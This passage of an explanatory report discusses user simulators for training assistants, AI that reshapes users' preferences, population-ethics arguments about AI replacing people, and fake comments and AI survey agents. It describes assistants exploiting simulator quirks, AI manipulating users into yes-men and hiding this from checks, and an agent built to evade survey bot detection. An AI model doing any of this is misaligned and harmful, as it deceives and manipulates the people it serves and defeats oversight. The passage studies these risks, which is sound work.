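Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulator affects the people who later use the assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator each copy practised with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT. Two judge models scored the assistant on each practice conversation, and those scores were the reward.

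Then 283 people used the assistants to write blog posts, stories or personal statements. At each turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores (out of 100) in simulated conversations.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with simulator trained on real users | How often people preferred it to the original |
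|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | n/a |
| Practised with role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Practised with simulator trained on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people couldn't tell the difference. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator did better with people, who also preferred it to the other assistant 57.3 per cent of the time.

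This is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters, but it doesn't show that training on a poor one hurts people. The 50.6 per cent result is a tie, with a margin of error from 46.5 to 54.9 per cent, so a small loss or a small gain is possible. The reward also came from the judges, so the assistant wasn't directly trained to make the simulated user happy.

An experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026) comes closer to the second complaint. It trained an assistant on customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user, once with very predictable wording and once with more varied wording. The assistant trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, this assistant's score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, even though it continued to do well with the simulated user it had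 trained with. The assistant trained with the more varied user kept its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually scored higher than the other assistant.

The reward in this experiment came from checking the database, so an assistant can come to depend on a simulator's quirks even when the simulator doesn't do the scoring. *LOGIGEN* suggests that the assistant had found phrasings that drew extra hints from DeepSeek. This is plausible, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it. The unfamiliar user was also a language model, so it is unknown how the assistant would have done with a person.

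*UserRL* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that assistants trained on simulated users tended to do better with real ones. The real users were five doctoral students in computer science, who sometimes gave subtle hints despite instructions not to reveal answers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* criticizes the test for its small size and for a simplified procedure that could leak information. The result shows that people can be more helpful than a simulator, but it is weak evidence for any broader conclusion.

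The second complaint is much less well supported than the first. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to harm the users whose ratings it is trained to maximize, but those users were also simulated. To establish the complaint, someone would have to find an assistant whose score with its simulator rose during training while real people became worse off.

### Better simulators and harder decoys

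If unrealistic simulators are the problem, making them more realistic should help, and Suh and colleagues' results support this. On a benchmark built from real users' requests, the assistant beat its original version in 68 per cent of comparisons after training with a medium-sized simulator that had itself been trained on real users, and in 75 per cent after training with a larger one. Using a larger role-player made no clear difference.

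It is hard to tell when a simulator has become more realistic. Gul and colleagues rewarded one for keeping to its task and for fooling a detector meant to distinguish simulated users from real ones. When they left the detector unchanged, the frozen recognizer problem recurred, with the simulator as the optimizer. Within 75 training steps, the simulator learned to write much longer messages and take fewer turns. This fooled the detector, but on other tests the simulator looked less natural than one given no reward for naturalness.

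They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a usable conversation 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator. Real conversations met the same standard 80.2 per cent of the time. UserLM-2.0 costs an estimated 11 cents per hundred usable conversations, compared with about $205 when GPT-5.6 Sol plays the user.

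To pass as natural, a conversation had to fool only one of three detectors, and the detectors gave conflicting results on whether the reward-based training had helped. Pangram's average score for human authorship rose from 51 to 59 per cent, but the average from a detector trained specifically to recognize this simulator's conversations fell from 25 to 9 per cent. That detector gave real conversations 96 per cent. The same training can therefore improve a simulator and also help it pass as human. UserLM-2.0 follows its instructions much more faithfully than its starting version did and is more likely to get past a general-purpose detector, but it still has habits that a specialized detector can spot.

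An assistant in training could find those habits too. Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations unlike any the simulator was trained on, where the simulator's replies become unrealistic and the assistant can exploit them. They suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, or retraining the simulator on people's conversations with the latest assistant. Simulating only a few turns makes it harder for the assistant to learn behavior that helps only later in a conversation, such as asking good questions early. Retraining the simulator requires more human data, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

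Simulators also need to reproduce rare users, not just the average one, because an assistant can learn to treat rare users differently from everyone else. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge simulators by individual replies or features of style, and it instead compares the whole range of real and simulated behaviour.

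Even a perfect simulator of users would approve of the wrong things whenever users do. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues tell Gemini to consider only what a user could notice, and to leave out judgements that a user lacks the knowledge to make. This is sensible if the aim is realism, but a faithful simulator will accept a convincing wrong answer for the same reason a person would, and a company could collect millions of such approvals overnight.

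Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. This is cheap enough to be practical, and it would catch an assistant that had only learned its simulator's quirks. It works less well for harms that nobody should test on people. A company can't recruit recovering addicts to find out whether its chatbot will encourage them to relapse, so it may have to rely on simulated addicts without being able to check how closely they resemble real ones.

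## People changed, or beings created, to be easily satisfied

Unlike a chatbot that lies about a booking, an AI that changes what its users want doesn't depend on their staying ignorant.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it keeps urging her to eat better. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. Her satisfaction is real and she endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found it horrifying when she made her original request.

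### A model in which preferences change

AI researchers often describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. This includes the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function is fixed, so a designer who uses it to represent someone's preferences assumes that those preferences don't change.

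Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects how a person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can score the same step differently when θ changes. The AI's action now affects the probability of the next θ as well as the next state of the world, so the AI can change the person much as it changes anything else.

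In their simplest example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores each showing at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose that he scores the AI doing nothing at 0 in both states, that he starts in his natural state, and that there are ten steps.

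| Whose preferences score each step | Always show him conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | **0** |
| Bob's at the time | **+800** | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | **+1,000** | 0 |

In the middle row, the first showing lowers the AI's total by 100 and the other nine together add 900. The total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three. In the bottom row, the total is positive after one step, because Bob judges that step after it has changed him.

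An *influence incentive* is a reason, created by the objective itself, for an AI to change the people whose satisfaction determines its score. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates this incentive if every policy that is best for the objective makes the person's θ develop differently than it would if the AI always did nothing. In Bob's case, scoring the AI by his current or final preferences creates an influence incentive, but scoring it by his initial preferences does not.

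A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time roughly matches the middle row, because each click reflects what the user is like at that moment. Ordinary training on human feedback roughly matches the bottom row, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences has its own problems, though it seems like the safe choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it pulls him back. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, since he will say he wants to stay a conspiracy theorist. Initial preferences can also give the AI a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI scored by that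 ambition would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it after he had come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each either risks influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Under it, Natural Bob vetoes every showing, so the AI does nothing. Another cautious objective allows only policies that leave the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway, and it also leads to inaction in most of the examples.

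A better formula may not settle the matter. Suppose a child scores piano practice at −100 but, after enough of it, would score it at +100. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many parents would insist on the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of a case may not determine which preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that an objective of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by shaping what they want.

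One of their results applies to a simple world in which the person has two possible sets of preferences and can never return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get a higher average score per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one, scoring by current preferences gives it an incentive to influence the person whenever it plans far enough ahead, however much satisfaction is lost at first. If the change loses 10,000 points of satisfaction and then gains one point a day, the gains make up for the loss in about 27 years. A shorter planning horizon would prevent this but can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later, so a recommender is more likely to use it if it plans only a short way ahead.

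### Fanatics and yes-men

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looked for a sign that an AI was changing people instead of learning from them. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* starts with an AI that must satisfy human preferences and can give people almost any values through drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda. The AI earns points for achieving whatever goal people agree to, so it has a reason to turn them into *fanatics* for the goal on which it can score highest.

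Suppose the AI can score at most 10 by satisfying someone who wants a tidy garden and 50 by satisfying someone who wants a long fence. It will produce people who care only about fences. Multiplying all the garden scores by 10 is just an arbitrary change of units, but the AI will now make people want gardens instead, since 100 is more than 50. If the AI couldn't change people, the new units would make no difference, because a gardener would still get the tidiest garden possible.

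Under a test Armstrong suggests, learning is honest if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the values the AI started with. If a small change to the AI's objective would have produced people with quite different values, the AI has probably been choosing those values for them.

He also says the test fails because the AI could turn people into *yes-men*, who agree to anything it suggests. AIs with very different starting values would all find yes-men useful, so the values people ended up with would hardly depend on which AI had altered them, and the alteration would pass as honest learning. One could instead check what the yes-men later agreed to, which would still vary with the AI's values, but the AI could wait to ask them until nobody was checking. Any other alteration that suits nearly every AI, such as making people easier to please in general, would also pass the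 test.

### What recommender systems do to their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts or videos people see. The simulated users' tastes are directions on a circle. They all start near 130 degrees and drift towards tastes that the users expect the recommender to serve well. In some regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so the recommender has an incentive to influence users because it can win more engagement by shifting their tastes there.

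A recommender that planned for the long run drove users' tastes to one spot, and one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The long-run recommender scored higher for engagement, at 7.49 against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. But its selections scored lower when judged by the tastes users started with (−0.08 against 1.99) or by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations (−1.09 against 2.01).

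This is the middle row of Bob's table with many users instead of one, and it is just as artificial. The researchers chose a set-up in which the recommender would benefit from changing people. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

Experiments with real people have since measured some influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active users of X in the United States in 2023. They paid each person to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched thought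 the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The researchers told PsyPost (2026) that such effects are small by the usual conventions but had appeared after only seven weeks.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following them after it is switched off. That could also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, which could account for some of the difference.

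The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions and that the change can last, but it isn't evidence of an influence incentive. X's algorithm promoted posts that attracted many more likes and comments, and the shift to the right may have been a side effect. The experiment didn't show that the new opinions made users easier to engage, and switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on their well-being or party loyalty.

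A change in what people click on doesn't always mean that the people have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a content-moderation campaign unexpectedly made a platform more engaging, and the effect outlasted the campaign. Much of the evidence pointed to the recommender, which had learned from users' behavior during the campaign and adjusted what it showed them.

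A prediction alone can affect people's judgement. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* describes laboratory experiments in which volunteers rated jokes after hearing how much "the system" expected them to like each one. The predictions biased their ratings, especially when they were precise numbers. A company that tests its recommender by asking people for ratings could therefore be measuring the effect of its own predictions, though changing how someone rates a joke is much less significant than changing their values.

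### Ways of counting people

If an AI can also make new beings, its best plan depends on how its objective counts people. In the 1,000-unit example, satisfying an existing person takes 100 units, altering one takes 10, and making a contented being takes 1. Suppose there are 100 existing people, all dissatisfied, and removing a person takes 1 unit. A satisfied person scores 1, and a dissatisfied or dead person scores 0. The average score covers only those alive at the end.

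| What the AI maximizes | Satisfy 10 people | Alter all 100 people | Make 1,000 beings | Satisfy 9 people and remove 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction | 10 | 100 | **1,000** | 9 |
| Average satisfaction | 0.10 | **1.00** | 0.91 | **1.00** |
| Satisfaction of the original 100 | 10 | **100** | 0 | 9 |
| Satisfaction of the original 100, by their original wants | **10** | 0 | 0 | 9 |

An AI that maximizes the total score makes new beings. Removing someone merely for being dissatisfied doesn't raise the total, since that person already scores 0. But the AI has a reason to remove anyone, even someone perfectly satisfied, if the resources that sustain them could support a contented being instead. If dissatisfied people scored less than 0, removing them would raise the total directly.

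An AI that maximizes the average has no reason to create huge numbers of beings but, as Hibbard warned, it does have a reason to get rid of anyone dissatisfied. It could reach a perfect average with just 101 units by removing all 100 people and making one contented being. Hibbard suggested counting dead people as maximally unhappy, which would prevent this. Satisfying 9 people and removing 91 would then give an average of 0.09. Altering everybody would still give a perfect score, so the AI would do that instead.

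A fixed list of people removes the reward for making new beings, and because the dead score 0, killing someone on the list gains nothing either. But altering people is still ten times as effective as helping them. The bottom row, which scores people by their original wants, is the only one where the AI does best by helping people as they are. Using original wants creates the lock-in problem. That row also leaves out anyone born later, so the misery of a child born tomorrow would not affect the score. The designers could add newborns to the list, but then the AI could make beings that qualify as newborns.

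### If the new beings are happy

The contented beings are decoys, but they may still have value. If they are persons and really are satisfied, a world with 1,000 of them might be better than one with ten satisfied people and 90 disappointed ones, whatever their designers intended.

According to the *total view* in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, explains that on this view, adding a happy person is good in itself, even if nobody else benefits. How good it is depends on how much better that person's life is than a neutral one.

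In *Taking Life*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2011) considers the argument that people may eat meat because they replace each animal they kill with another that has an equally pleasant life. On the total view, he writes, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles for something valuable, so breaking one doesn't matter if the contents go into another. He points out that the argument also leads to a conclusion meat eaters wouldn't like, that if happy lives are good wherever they occur, people ought to make way for a much larger number of small, happy animals.

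A supporter of the total view could still object that the AI counts satisfied beings rather than well-being, and a being that is content with almost anything may not have much well-being. If a satisfied human life contains 200 times as much well-being as a contented being's life, ten satisfied people have 2,000 units of well-being between them and the 1,000 beings have only 1,000. But the objection fails if the AI can give the beings rich enough lives without using more resources.

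The philosopher Jan Narveson rejects the total view. Broome (2005) quotes his remark that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Narveson (1967) argues that people who don't exist are not a special kind of people, so nobody misses out if a happy being never comes into existence. Narveson has since given up utilitarianism but still thinks that creating someone doesn't benefit anyone. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit calls a principle of this kind "person-affecting", as opposed to an impersonal principle such as "increase happiness". Applied strictly, a person-affecting principle gives the AI no reason to make contented beings for their own sake, and strong reasons not to harm existing people in order to make them.

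Anyone who adopts a strict person-affecting principle to exclude the contented beings must also accept its other implications, which are hard to defend. Singer borrows a case from Parfit in which one pregnant woman could spare her child a serious disability by taking a harmless pill, and another woman could avoid the same disability by waiting three months to conceive. Neither bothers, and most people think they have done equally wrong. Yet the second woman's child can't complain, because a different child would have been born if she had waited. Climate policy raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it affects who meets whom and therefore who exists in later centuries. The principle also gives no reason, apart from effects on others, to avoid creating someone whose whole life would be miserable.

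### Minds that gain more from the same resources

The philosopher Robert Nozick used an imaginary *utility monster* as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose, so maximizing total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computer technology could produce a similar being, which they call a *super-beneficiary* because it gets well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency.

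They describe nine ways this could happen. Software is quick and easy to copy, and digital minds could cost much less to support than human bodies. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster, and so fit many years of experience into one. They could feel more pleasure than humans, whose pleasure evolved to encourage reproduction and is limited by boredom and tolerance. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one.

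One of the nine is a made-to-order being of the kind in the 1,000-unit example. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds that want at least fourteen stars to exist, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would say that satisfying such silly preferences does nothing for anyone's well-being. Shulman and Bostrom reply that designers could instead give a mind preferences for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. The mind could smile, feel joy and approve of its own desires. So a stricter definition of satisfaction would set a higher standard for the new beings, but they could still meet it.

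An online critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper does not distinguish one being that benefits more than any human could from a large number of beings that together outweigh humanity. The difference matters for the choice of objective. The contented beings in the 1,000-unit example outweigh people only because there are so many of them, so limiting their number would prevent this. That limit would not stop a single utility monster. Switching from the total to the average would not help either, because the monster would raise both.

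The problem can arise without utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income paid equally to everyone. If digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do, and they multiply rapidly, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Person-affecting principles don't help once the digital minds exist, because their interests then count like anyone else's. An AI that followed Narveson's principle would have no reason to create such minds, but if someone else created them, it would have to consider their interests too.

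Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the new minds everything. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as humans keeping everything, from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. This second estimate depends on how large the total becomes. Humanity's share of 1,000 units would be a tenth of a unit, which satisfies no one, but its share of 100 million units would be 10,000, enough to satisfy all 100 people in the example without changing them.

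Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement for protecting humans would be harder to sustain once humans were heavily outnumbered. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds designed to be happy and to want to uphold it. They recognize that shaping a mind's preferences to secure its consent may be objectionable, much as people might object to genetically engineering children to respect existing institutions.

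### What would make replacement a loss

Singer does not think people are replaceable in the way some animals may be, because people see themselves as existing over time and want to go on living, and killing them frustrates that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why newly created preferences couldn't outweigh someone's desire to live, if other people's preferences sometimes can. An AI that replaced people with contented beings would in effect be treating the new beings' preferences as outweighing people's desire to live.

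Singer answers that creating a preference and then satisfying it is not in itself good. Nobody makes themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. A new preference is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. On this view, creating 1,000 beings and fully satisfying their preferences adds no value, while each existing person's wishes that the AI frustrates count as a loss.

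But nobody satisfies every preference, so on this view every human life leaves a debit, and it would have been better if none of us had been born. To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences. He thinks a universe of people with rich lives, or a universe of happy sheep, is better than one without sentient life.

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this defence fails. If having children is permissible because the value of a good life can outweigh the frustrated desires it contains, then enough good new lives can also outweigh one person's frustrated desire to go on living. If nothing could outweigh a frustrated desire, having children would be wrong. McMahan also rejects the ledger itself, because if satisfying a desire only cancelled a debit, it could never make anyone's life good.

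McMahan concludes that the main question is whether there are impersonal reasons to produce more well-being, or only reasons to benefit individuals who exist or will exist anyway. It doesn't much matter whether well-being consists of pleasure or satisfied preferences. If there are no impersonal reasons, any replacement of people is a loss, because the new beings' happiness gives no reason to create them. McMahan rejects the view that there are no such reasons because it would also mean there is no reason against creating a miserable being.

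McMahan's own position needs two premises. The first is that a reason to satisfy someone's existing interest is considerably stronger than an impersonal reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone else. People have an especially strong interest in staying alive, because they are closely connected psychologically to their future selves. So the first premise rules out replacing a person with one somewhat happier being, but perhaps not with a million such beings. McMahan therefore adds a second premise, a moral constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he thinks it makes replacing a person impermissible in practice.

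An AI that simply maximizes satisfaction can't use either premise. Giving existing people extra weight would be a step towards the first, but enough new beings can outweigh them at any finite weight. An objective that scores only outcomes also leaves out a constraint against killing, because that constraint limits what the AI may do.

The constraint would also permit a slower kind of replacement. An AI could treat everyone alive today well, encourage them to have no children, and fill the world with contented beings as they died. It would kill nobody, and if people came to prefer childlessness, it might frustrate few of their wishes. Narveson's principle gives little reason to object, because the children who would otherwise have been born are no more real than the beings that take their place. Calling this a loss requires a further premise, such as that humanity's continuation is valuable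 in itself, or that people's present hopes for their descendants should count even after the AI has persuaded them not to have children.

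## Chatbots and invented people counted as members of the public

Anyone who wants to change a government's count of public letters or a pollster's results can try to submit responses from invented people. In the cases below, this was done by marketing firms, a consultant, a student and researchers looking for weaknesses, so we can't infer from their motives what an AI would want. But the cases are good evidence about tests of whether a respondent is a real person, because the fakes had to pass such tests in real use. The people running these counts meant to hear from the public, unlike developers who knowingly train an assistant on simulated users.

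### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. US agencies normally have to invite public comments before they change a rule, and the FCC received more than 22 million. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law & Crime's summary of a 2021 report by the New York Attorney General, Letitia James.

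About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on the campaign. One executive wrote that the organizers wanted the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

The campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. Most of the comments were supposed to come from visitors to marketing pages that offered rewards, such as discounted children's films, and invited them to join the campaign. Nearly every firm made up the responses instead. The largest, Fluent, submitted about 4.8 million comments without asking anyone for consent, according to Gizmodo's *Telecoms Paid Henchmen to Flood FCC With Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*. Another firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people. BuzzFeed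 News reports in *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* that the firm had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen and posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though the organizers had ignored warning signs. The organizers had ordered comments from willing people, but their contractors found it easier to supply comments without recruiting anyone.

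Another 9.3 million comments supported net neutrality under invented identities, according to the Attorney General's report quoted in CircleID's *Millions of Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC Were Fake* (2021). TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) reports that a 19-year-old student in California sent 7.7 million of these, using a website that makes up names and a disposable email service.

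No single check would have reliably caught both frauds. Comparing names and addresses with public records would have exposed the people the student invented, but not the lead generators' fraud, which used real people's details. Contacting those people would have exposed the lead generators, but a confirmation email to one of the student's disposable addresses might have reached the student.

### What the agency checked

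The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the FCC's comment system in its 2019 report *Federal Rulemaking*. GAO reported that the form required a name and a postal address but accepted any characters in those fields, even a single letter. The FCC didn't store the sender's internet address with the comment, and it let campaigns submit comments in bulk.

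The form was also meant to check email addresses, but Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* found that only 3 per cent of comments had definitely gone through that check. About 57 per cent used a temporary address or one that appeared on another comment, and more than 9,000 gave an address without an @ sign. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in the same second.

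Bulk comments can be genuine, since campaign groups often give supporters a text to send. Only 6 per cent of the comments, or about 1.3 million, had a unique text. If the roughly 4 million comments outside the Attorney General's count of fakes were genuine, then most genuine comments used a shared text, and deleting every comment with a shared text would have removed more genuine comments than it kept.

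The FCC's defence was that it doesn't count comments. Boizelle (2019), in *Statement of Ashley Boizelle*, told the Senate on the agency's behalf that a rulemaking "is not a public opinion survey". The law requires an agency to respond to significant arguments, and an argument is just as good whoever sends it. This is a reasonable way to write rules, but it doesn't work for a preference criterion, which depends on how many people want something and how much. Boizelle also acknowledged that making it easier to comment makes the system easier to abuse. Two years after the consultation, the FCC was still exploring CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated submissions.

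It is hard to say whether the fake comments affected the FCC's decision to repeal the rules in December 2017. In a simple tally, those for and against repeal would nearly have cancelled out. But they obscured a very one-sided set of genuine-looking comments. Stanford researchers identified about 800,000 comments that were unique and not automatically generated, and read 1,000 of them. All but three opposed the repeal (Education Week, 2018). These commenters were probably real people, but people who write their own comments aren't a random sample of the public.

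GAO later surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies, to check whether they had made the comments. Depending on the agency, 5 to 30 per cent said they hadn't, according to MeriTalk. At eight of the agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey could not cover them.

### An AI that answers surveys

A fake comment needs only a name and a few sentences, but a survey respondent has to give dozens of consistent answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes building an AI agent that could give such answers.

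One part of the agent reads the survey page and enters the answers. It imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types with occasional mistakes. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. It receives an invented profile, including age, education, income, state and political party, along with its own earlier answers. It also receives a prompt of about 500 words, with instructions to stay in character and to have human limitations but no guidance on particular questions. In one case the agent played an 88-year-old with three children who spent no time at children's sports because hers had grown up.

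Westwood gave the agent 20 questions that researchers use to catch machines and careless people, and repeated each with 300 profiles. The agent made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7 per cent of tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as writing a program in FORTRAN.

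When one added instruction told the agent to favour the Republicans, it chose their candidate for 2028 in 97.3 per cent of trials, up from 38.3 per cent, while still reporting the party in its profile. Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 false answers, depending on the poll, would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small because the lead in a close poll is only a few people. A lead of two percentage points among 1,599 respondents is about 32 people, so 33 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it.

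Westwood didn't try this on a live poll. An attacker would need accounts with the polling company, and the company would have to select those accounts for the poll. Polls that recruit people by postal address are probably immune. To save time, Westwood generated most of the answers without the part of the agent that imitates typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8 per cent pass rate measures what the agent answered, not how it behaved on the page.

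### How many survey answers come from AI

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. Some tests were useless because agents passed them or people failed them, so the researchers kept five that many agents but few people failed. The best one looked for typing that was too fast or too regular, or that used too few keystrokes. Two others hid instructions in transparent text, which an AI reads but a person doesn't see.

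They then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with between 76 and 205 respondents on each. The table gives some of the results.

| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents by experts who hadn't seen the tests | 100% |
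| Agent by an expert who had seen the tests | 0% |

The platform figures are not exact counts of AI agents, because the tests could mistake a person who looks up an answer or pastes text in an odd way for an agent, and could miss a very good agent. Still, the difference between the rates on Prolific and Mechanical Turk is too large to be chance, and Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate among people surveyed in person. When agents using an improved version of Westwood's prompt worked alone, the tests detected them every time.

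The suspicious answers changed the results. Asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, respondents on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 from people surveyed in person. Removing those who had failed a test lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer clearly different from the in-person average.

The agent in the last row passed all four of the tests it attempted. (Its designer left out the fifth, Google's reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking terms of use.) It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody could make money this way. But someone trying to change a poll's result isn't doing it for the payment. At that price, 52 false answers would cost about $324, so the main protection would be that the attacker doesn't know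 the tests. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think that Westwood's article and its sequels overstate the problem and confuse several different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their criticism fits the results for the best platforms better than those for the worst. Much of what looks like AI may be human fraud. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how a researcher named Litman investigated apparent bots and found that they were often people abroad with poor English who filled in surveys for money. In a poll of American voters, a person who pretends to be one is still a substitute for a real voter, and a test for being human won't exclude them.

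### AI-written comments on clean air rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the plan, which its board rejected by seven votes to five. Records obtained by the *Los Angeles Times*, whose investigation Government Technology reprinted, show that the comments came from CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the consultant had ties to industry.

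It is less clear whether the people named in the comments agreed to send them. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate in March 2026. If residents objected to the plan and let software write the email, the board heard from 20,000 real opponents, much as it would have with a form letter. If they knew nothing about it, the case resembles the broadband campaign. The text of a comment can't settle this, because a language model can write the same comment whether or not the person agreed to it.

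AI also removes one of the clues investigators had in 2017, because a language model can write 20,000 objections that have little in common except their conclusion. Pew found fake-looking batches partly by grouping comments with nearly identical wording. Some campaigns already varied their text by swapping phrases, and one batch of 86,237 comments contained no two exactly alike, but the pattern was still easy to see.

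### How a personhood credential works

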